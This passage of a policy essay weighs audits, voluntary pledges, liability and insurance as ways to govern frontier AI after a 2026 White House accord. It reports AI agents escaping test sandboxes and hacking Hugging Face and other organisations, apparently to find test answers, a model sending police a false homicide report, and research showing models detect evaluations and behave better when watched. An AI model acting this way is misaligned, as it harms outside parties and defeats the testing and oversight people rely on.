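Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Bill Wright of Everpure, a data storage company, told MeriTalk, in *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, that its structure mirrors how organisations already manage financial and cybersecurity risk. The National Law Review adds the good argument that detailed technical rules could be obsolete within months, whereas a requirement for working, independently tested controls would stay useful for longer. Developers also understand their models better than any official.

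But financial auditing owes much of its reliability to law. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy company, and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, made executives certify their accounts under threat of prison and created a public board to inspect the auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, although they picked many of the riskier ones. The White House accord has similar layers of oversight but lacks the inspectors and penalties.

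Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, similarly objects that the accord neither defines "alignment" nor proposes a way to measure it (cited in Nautilus, *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*). A company could therefore monitor alignment by its own definition, find nothing wrong and still comply with the accord.

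The Biden administration tried much the same approach in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments on safety. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Ben Buchanan, who helped to write them, says that officials knew pledges would not be enough and followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, contrasts AI with the drug industry, where companies can't approve their own drugs, and with aviation, where Boeing can't certify its own aircraft. Boeing is a weaker example of independent oversight than this suggests, because the FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees.

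Sanger also reports that the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. The four layers do not include this promise, which Amodei and Altman had made separately two weeks earlier. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu.

### What an external audit can establish

Checking whether staff follow the company's own rules is the easiest kind of audit. If the rules require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, the auditor can sample the records and count the exceptions. Finding out whether a model can do something dangerous is harder, because it requires technical tests and the skill to get the best performance out of the model. Judging whether the safeguards are good enough is the hardest, because somebody has to decide what standard they should meet.

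Under the accord, auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". This is largely the easiest question, and a favourable finding means little if the company's own rules are poor.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in demand for them and in rules that favour established firms, but her criticisms are specific enough to judge on their merits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope, tests what falls inside it and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator may even have helped design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and reports that state what the evaluators left out.

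Auditors also need access to more than a model's answers, because those show only how it responds to the questions they ask. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors should be able to study a model's internal workings, retrain it to see what abilities its safeguards conceal, and read documents about how the developer built it. Wright similarly told MeriTalk that auditors need records of the training data, of how a model has changed and of what it did after release. Developers have some reason to resist, because any outsider who can examine the weights might leak them. Having auditors work on the developer's premises and computers would reduce that risk.

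Even with full access, an auditor of an AI model faces a problem that financial auditors don't, because the model might detect the test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI model could learn to do something similar without anybody programming it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues used 1,000 records of tests and real use to measure how well models can tell the two apart. Shown one of each, Google's best model at the time could pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Later models may well be better at it.

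An AI model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. When Anthropic examined its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in 2025, researchers suppressed some of the internal signals associated with suspecting a test, and the model misbehaved more often. Good behaviour under audit is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, particularly for loss of control. Audits remain useful for security because a lock works the same way during an inspection, although the staff responsible for locking it may be more careful.

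### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law already required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants for two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a different system, in which the regulator assigned auditors at random and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Other engineers repeated some measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

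Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the legal limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. Suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

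The Gujarat study was a randomised trial that checked audits against repeat measurements, which is rare in research on regulation. It can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. It also doesn't show that audits work without a regulator. Gujarat's regulator received the reports and could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, whereas under the White House accord only the company receives reports. Engineers in Gujarat could also check an audit by putting a probe in the chimney again, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model would resist correction.

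The auditors in both groups of the trial came from the same profession and measured the same gases, but they became far more honest when the plants stopped choosing them. The accord's signatories could copy this by paying into a common fund that assigned auditors to companies. Instead, each is due to hire its own auditor by the end of December.

### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared strict new laws, and in 1989 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution, safety and relations with neighbours. Every member company had to take part. But for years the association did not expel companies that ignored the codes or require outside checks.

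*Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Members improved their environmental performance no faster than the others, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want the reputation of membership without doing what it requires.

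Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicates this verdict. They estimated in 2013 that taking part in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16 percent but cut its accidents by about 69 percent. Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so neither estimate is as reliable as the result from Gujarat. Self-regulation seems to have worked better where the companies bore more of the harm themselves. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, while most of the harm from air pollution falls on people outside the plant.

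After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from rival plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. By the industry's figures, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. INPO can't be credited with the whole decline, because plants were also learning from the accident and facing tougher government rules over the same period.

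In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributed INPO's success to a shared fear. Every operator knew that one more bad accident anywhere could finish the whole industry, so each had a reason to care about the weakest plant. But peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The owner listened only after the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, learnt in 1987 that staff had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the owner that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

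Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies, and a disaster at one would hurt them all. But AI companies compete much harder. Most electric utilities in the 1980s had a monopoly in their own area, so a utility lost no customers by telling another how to run a reactor safely. An AI developer that discloses how it found and fixed a flaw may help a rival overtake it.

### Developers' own promises

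Most frontier developers have also written their own safety policies, with rules that take effect when a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. But the company itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it can rewrite the rules.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies, including some that joined after July 2023, on what they had publicly disclosed about meeting the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The scores may understate what developers did, because a company could have had good security without disclosing it. But they show how little outsiders could verify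 about weight security, which matters a great deal for misuse, two years after the commitments.

Anthropic's 2023 pledge to halt development was among the strongest promises made by any AI developer. The company dropped it in February 2026 and would now delay development only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors. It instead publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of planned safety work.

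Anthropic gave other reasons besides its fear of less cautious rivals. Tests were less conclusive than it had hoped, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the strongest safeguards, especially security against the most capable governments, were probably beyond any one company, and politicians showed little interest in requiring every company to adopt them.

These reasons are serious, and a company that kept the pledge might have declined without achieving anything. But they also give reason to doubt that voluntary policies can control a civilisation-scale risk. Competitive pressure is strongest when models are improving fastest, which is probably when a pause would be most valuable. In effect, Anthropic has admitted that it cannot be relied on to stop alone, which supports Amodei's later argument for binding everyone by law.

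Developers sometimes hold back without being forced to. Nautilus reports that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. That was a commercial sacrifice for a company in a race, and sceptics of self-regulation should count it as evidence against their view. But according to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day the accord was signed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking into outside systems. Staff had seen the problem in time, but the company's controls evidently allowed executives to ignore their warnings.

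### Grades of assurance

Miles Brundage, formerly a senior policy adviser at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop standards for auditing frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that auditors should state how much confidence each audit justifies, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them, much as outside testers do today. At level 4, they would verify a developer's claims continuously, with methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. Rival governments could then rely on the results to enforce a treaty.

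The institute recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2, which requires deeper access to non-public information, as an early goal for the most advanced. The higher levels need techniques that nobody has fully developed. The levels apply the graded approach to evidence, and they address one of Desai's worries because a reader could no longer mistake a brief visit for a thorough examination. But if stricter assurance should go with worse possible harm, a civilisation-scale risk calls for level 4, and auditors can currently offer at most level 1 or 2.

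Better audits would help whoever has to decide about a model, and the Gujarat trial suggests that some of the improvement would cost little. Under the White House accord, the company makes that decision itself. An auditor who concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep training would report to a committee of directors, whose task is to ensure that the company fixes the problem. The accord does not require the committee to stop the training while the company works on the fix.

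## Liability and insurance

People harmed by an AI developer can sue it regardless of how its board responds to an audit, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to take care. In a blog post, LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, calls liability the most suitable policy tool for many AI risks. Some members of Congress want to create new rights to sue. While the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, also urged legislators to take liability seriously.

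### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) argued that the choice between leaving a danger to the courts and regulating it depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do. Each company can choose its own precautions, whereas a less informed regulator will demand too much of some and too little of others. Frontier developers know more about their models than any government does. But to choose the right precautions against a catastrophe, they would need some idea of how likely it is, and their own staff's estimates differ enormously.

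A court needs knowledge too, because in a negligence case it has to decide what a careful developer would have done. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tug without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, still found the owner at fault, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo a storm could sink. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary safety standards can have legal force, since a court may treat them as evidence of what is reasonable. Claimants could therefore cite the minimum standards due under the White House accord against a company that ignored them.

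Companies are likely to escape lawsuits when harm is hard to trace. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's free model. A patient who follows bad advice can probably sue the local company, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. After an engineered pandemic, claimants would have to prove that a model gave the criminal real help, and the developer would hold most of the records. Courts also often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the link between someone else's carelessness and the harm. Nuclear operators can't rely on this defence if their security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues want the same rule for AI companies.

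Relying on the courts can cost less than regulation, because cases arise only after something goes wrong, while a regulator must be funded every year. That saving matters when there are too many people to supervise individually, as with drivers, but it is a weak reason to leave frontier AI to the courts, because there are only a few frontier developers. An agency with 1,000 staff, at $300,000 each per year, would cost $300 million a year, which is small compared with the possible harm.

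### Harm larger than the company

Shavell's condition about ability to pay causes the most trouble for liability. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer has $500 billion and faces a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and a precaution costing $20 billion would halve that chance. The precaution is worth 0.5 percent of $10 trillion to society, or $50 billion, so the developer ought to take it. But no court can make the developer pay more than it has, so to the developer the precaution is worth only 0.5 percent of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion. If it cares only about money, it won't take the precaution.

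The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $4 trillion to lose. Once the possible harm exceeds what a company owns, a larger harm doesn't increase the company's potential loss, so this developer would spend the same amount on safety whether the catastrophe cost $1 trillion or $1,000 trillion. Liability therefore stops getting stricter beyond that point, although under the argument from severity it should be strictest for the largest harms.

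Having too few assets to cover the harm can also make precautions cheaper for a company, because if it goes bankrupt, the money it spent on safety would have gone to its victims anyway. But because the probability is so low, this reduces the $20 billion by only about $100 million.

Companies seem to respond to the limit on what they can lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence of this from environmental accidents. In one of the studies it cites, the economist Judson Boomhower examined a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to carry a form of insurance against the damage they left behind. Under the rule, small producers' environmental records improved, and much of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

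If AI caused human extinction, no court or claimant would survive, so the developer would pay no damages, however careless it had been. Liability could even shift safety spending away from the worst dangers, because a developer may save on damages by guarding against a $1 billion accident but not by guarding against extinction.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award extra damages when an AI system causes a survivable harm in a way that shows it might have caused an uninsurable one. If an agent escaped its developer's control and emptied some bank accounts before anyone could stop it, the developer would compensate the account holders and also pay punitive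 damages for the much larger disaster it had risked. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would drop that requirement.

If releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, the expected harm is $80 billion, using the earlier value of $8,000 trillion for extinction. If the release also has a 10 percent chance of causing a survivable accident of the same kind, the court would have to award $800 billion after that accident for the developer's expected liability to equal the expected harm. Few companies could pay this, so the judgment-proof problem returns. If survivable accidents were more likely, each award could be smaller.

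US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the bank customers lost $1 billion, a punitive award of $800 billion would be 800 times their compensation.

Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of extinction, about which experts disagree widely. Because liability for a near miss could ruin a developer, developers would have a strong reason to hide one, so Weil's proposal would probably work best alongside a legal duty to report incidents. The proposal can't help if the first serious accident causes extinction, but it does give developers a reason to care about what a small accident reveals, which ordinary compensation does not.

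### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and Weil thinks they could extend it to frontier AI. Courts would then not need to decide how a careful developer trains a model. Trout points out another advantage. Under negligence, courts mostly compare a company with the best practice in its industry, despite cases like that of the tug. An industry can therefore limit its liability by keeping its standards low, which would not work under strict liability.

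Making one party pay for all the harm a product causes can leave others careless. A commenter on *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection because users can often prevent harm too. Another commenter asks whether such a policy would mean that the attacks of 11 September 2001 should have bankrupted Boeing, which made the aircraft. A narrower rule could make developers strictly liable when they lose control of their own systems but keep the negligence standard for misuse by criminals.

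The European Union has moved some way in this direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, covers software and lets courts presume a defect when a product is too complex for the victim to prove one. The Union abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in 2025. But neither strict liability nor easier proof increases a developer's assets, so the developer would still not pay for the $20 billion precaution.

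### What insurers will cover

A legislature could make developers buy insurance. A developer would pay part of the cost of a possible disaster each year through its premiums, instead of gambling that the disaster will never happen. If the developer became safer and the insurer noticed, the premium would fall.

Insurers now mostly cover small AI accidents. Trout found in 2025 that existing policies would probably pay for harms such as copyright violations and false statements by chatbots, and Tran reports that major insurers are trying out policies written for chatbots' errors. But Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers have also been adding exclusions for AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that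 exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer that would gain from more demand for AI insurance, although he says it did not fund his research. He considered whether AI companies could pay a sudden bill of $20 billion, which he takes to be the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it from their own resources, but that it could bankrupt several startups. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because investors might rescue them.

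Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, and its valuation has since grown more than thirtyfold. Its shares would fall sharply after a disaster, but having to pay $20 billion is now much less likely to ruin it. In the $10 trillion catastrophe example, though, $20 billion of insurance would cover only 0.2 percent of the harm.

Trout was surprised to conclude that insurers could help more with other problems than with developers' inability to pay. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Other pressures seem stronger to him. Developers are racing for customers, and research on rare disasters attracts few of them. Rivals can copy the results of safety research, so each company does too little of it. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all, and the founders who move fastest may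 be those who most underestimate the danger.

An insurer could counter some of these pressures because it doesn't compete to build the best model. It can inspect its clients, refuse cover to those that skip a precaution and pay for research that benefits all of them. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect power plants and adjusts each plant's premium partly according to what they find.

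Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else will pay, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout cites strong evidence of it among drivers. For pollution, the studies he reviews suggest that insurance sometimes makes small, frequent leaks worse but tends to reduce catastrophic ones. This pattern supports his proposal, though insurers are much more familiar with oil spills and leaking storage tanks than with a model that escapes control.

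### A narrow mandate

Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory:

| | The mandate he rejects | The mandate he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and companies that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
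| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Highly rated insurers, but not a subsidiary that insures only its parent |

Insurers could sell small policies under the first mandate and wait to learn from claims how dangerous AI is. Under the second, one accident could cost an insurer $2 billion, so it would have to study the danger beforehand.

Insurers probably wouldn't offer enough cover voluntarily. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects that a few would offer several hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, and that the market would fail somewhere above $500 million. He wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers don't form one. Even at 10 percent,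 a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could easily afford.

Because the policy has a limit, an insurer that has sold $2 billion of cover loses $2 billion whether an accident costs $2 billion or $10 trillion, so its incentive to prevent the worst harms is as weak as a judgment-proof developer's. Trout accepts that nobody can sell insurance against extinction, but hopes that preventing smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely, to the extent that they share causes. This is plausible for stolen models and badly contained agents, but more doubtful for a superintelligent system that behaved well until nobody could correct it.

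In other work, Trout suggests that the government could charge developers premiums for disasters that no company will insure. In the $10 trillion example, the premium would be 1 percent of the harm, or $100 billion. Halving the risk would save the developer $50 billion, so it would then buy the $20 billion precaution. But this is a tax on risk, and to set it correctly the government would have to know that the chance of catastrophe was 1 percent. One of the main attractions of liability was that officials didn't need to know that probability.

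Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers would regulate AI well. According to Trout's summary of their work, cyber insurers struggle to judge how risky a client's technology is, and base premiums largely on simple facts such as the client's size and industry. These insurers have also helped clients hire lawyers who conceal damaging information, which reduces liability but makes further harm more likely.

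Trout replies that a government agency would struggle with the same uncertainty, that insurers can insist on specific safeguards without pricing them exactly, and that even a crude premium discourages risky activity. He is right about the uncertainty, but a legislature can order an agency to publish what it learns about an accident, while an insurer that may have to pay for it has a reason not to disclose what it learns.

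### The nuclear pool

American nuclear operators share their liability under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator now buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator has to contribute up to a fixed sum per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at this amount, and Congress would have to decide who pays for anything above it.

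The arrangement has been enough for the accidents it has had to cover so far. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million. But as Kierans and colleagues observe, a cap on liability does not limit the harm. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at close to $200 billion, more than ten times the American pool.

Requiring nuclear operators to share accident costs also did less for safety than one might expect. Congress added this requirement in 1975, which gave each operator a financial interest in the others' safety. But operators would pay only after an accident, and Trout notes that they formed neither a mutual nor an effective safety body until after Three Mile Island in 1979. He therefore thinks an AI mutual should collect premiums in advance.

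A pool for AI would have fewer members and might face a far larger loss. If six developers each promised $50 billion, they would raise $300 billion, or 3 percent of a $10 trillion loss. A catastrophe at one company could also destroy investors' confidence in the others, which might leave them all unable to pay at once. Tran considers an international pool, because the worst harms would exceed what any one country could pay victims, but expects rivalry between governments to make agreement difficult.

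Nuclear insurance has always been combined with other controls on the danger. In the United States, a commercial reactor needs a federal licence to run, and government inspectors can shut it down. Price-Anderson is therefore a good precedent for insurance only when it is added to strong oversight.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Jensen Huang rejected new laws on AI. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most frontier developers use. Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, reports that Huang trusts market forces to manage the risks. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Закони не потрібні*, he regards safety as an engineering problem and believes that product-liability law already covers the dangers. Origo's *Nem látja a világvégét a mesterséges intelligencia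 miatt az Nvidia vezére* (2026) notes that stricter rules could slow Nvidia's growth, but adds that this doesn't refute Huang's argument.

David Sacks made a similar argument in reply to Amodei, writing, "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* (2026) quotes the post.

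Huang's faith in the market is reasonable for a chatbot that gives its users bad advice, because they can switch to a rival. Trout finds that market pressure does much more to prevent accidents that hurt customers than accidents that hurt strangers. Most victims of an engineered pathogen would be strangers to the developer, so they could not take their business elsewhere. Even ordinary software can hurt people who never chose it. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights around the world, according to Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Fight Splits the Industry in Two Camps*.

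Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies, answered Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale on 17 September in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026). He agrees that developers should pay for the damage they cause, but sees no reason for liability to rule out regulation. Airlines and aircraft makers face both, and he thinks commercial aviation needs both to be safe. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, agreed with him and pointed out that the car, drug and financial industries also combine government standards with liability.

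Marcus had made the same case to the Senate in May 2023. Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue AI companies, since industries usually capture the agencies meant to control them. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more, and that existing laws had gaps. Hawley's worry about capture is a good reason to keep the courts involved, because a company would find it harder to win over every judge and jury than one agency. According to Marcus, Hawley now wants both liability and regulation.

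In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. In his model, regulation alone falls short because the regulator's information is imperfect, and liability alone falls short because companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. A rule can require a judgment-proof developer to take the $20 billion precaution, while the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer that knows of some other danger a reason to do more than the rule requires.

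Sacks has a point if an approval process would replace liability. A developer with legal immunity for every approved model would have less reason to look for dangers that the regulator had missed. The same objection applies to proposals such as Dean Ball's, which would give developers legal protection in exchange for accepting private audits. But a legislature can require approval without granting immunity.

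Later in September, Huang said that AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down*, 2026). Nobody can use product liability law to force such a lab to shut down, because people normally can't bring a claim until someone has been hurt.

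## Existing statutes and agencies after the 2026 incidents

By the time Huang said this, AI agents had already broken into several organisations' computers, although no employee had told them to. The break-ins are a useful test of general law because the developers have admitted much of what happened and American authorities could investigate without a new statute.

### The incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that should have had no connection to the internet, but the models got out. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

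About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the court complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that agents targeted an Australian site containing health information, and lists more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. Independent researchers also blame OpenAI's agents for a May attack on RubyGems, a software package registry. OpenAI says it is investigating that attack.

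Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations, as Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports. In July one of its models sent police in Philadelphia a false report of a homicide, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Meta and Google have carried out hacks too.

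### The official response

The table shows the main legal steps that authorities and one non-profit had taken by early December 2026. When last reported, none had led to a fine, a settlement or a judgment.

| Who acted | Legal basis | Action | Latest reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, then testimony from Anthropic's executives | No case against either company by 4 November | Infobae |
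| California's attorney general | State unfair-competition law and public nuisance | Sued OpenAI on 16 November | No ruling | IBTimes UK |
| Florida's attorney general | State law on deceptive practices, among other grounds | Sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, and asked for a temporary injunction | Still seeking the injunction on 9 November | Dickinson Wright |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit | California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws | Sued OpenAI | OpenAI is contesting the case | Dickinson Wright |
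| European Commission | The EU's AI Act | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October | Considering formal investigations in December or January | Newsit |

Of these agencies, only the European Commission is using a law written for AI. Under that law, it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual sales.

The FTC's inquiry covers the whole industry, including METR, a research group that OpenAI and Anthropic used to analyse their incidents. Under the federal statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, and it can act before the injury happens because the statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" it. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to use this power against the hotel company Wyndham, whose weak security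 had let hackers steal guests' card details. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights shared by a whole community. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also points out that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A developer's own warnings can therefore become evidence against it, which gives its lawyers another reason to advise against giving them.

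Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. Most of the incidents may not have been attacks on anyone else.

Bonta seeks fines of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is very little money for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every user whom OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Those orders would probably matter more than the fines.

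OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If OpenAI is right, that is a good argument for rules that bind every laboratory, because an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google.

### Whose intention counts

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that nobody had brought criminal charges over the Hugging Face attack by 13 October. The central offences in the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, require intentional access to a computer without permission.

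If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to help with a company project, prosecutors could probably have charged both the employee and OpenAI. American courts hold a company criminally responsible for crimes its employees commit as part of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, and they treat the employees' intent as the company's. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the attack would read like an indictment with a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

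But the replacement changes the legal position. Courts don't recognise an AI agent as having intentions, so there are none to attribute to the company. Dickinson Wright explains that a leading statement of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. This helps people who sue for negligence or breach of contract, because the company can't blame the program as a separate party. In a hacking prosecution, though, the government would have to prove that a person had the intention, and Johnson reports that nobody at OpenAI directed or even suggested the attack.

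Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit in the department, told Johnson he would not look to the current Act for such hacks. Even its offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who intentionally gained access. Australian federal law has a similar difficulty, because its basic offence of accessing restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised.

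Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thinks a developer can plead ignorance only once, because after a second or third incident companies know what their agents can do. Such knowledge is strong evidence of carelessness. It is weaker evidence of a crime under the present Act, because a company can know that its model might hack somebody without knowing, at the time, that the model is inside Hugging Face's servers.

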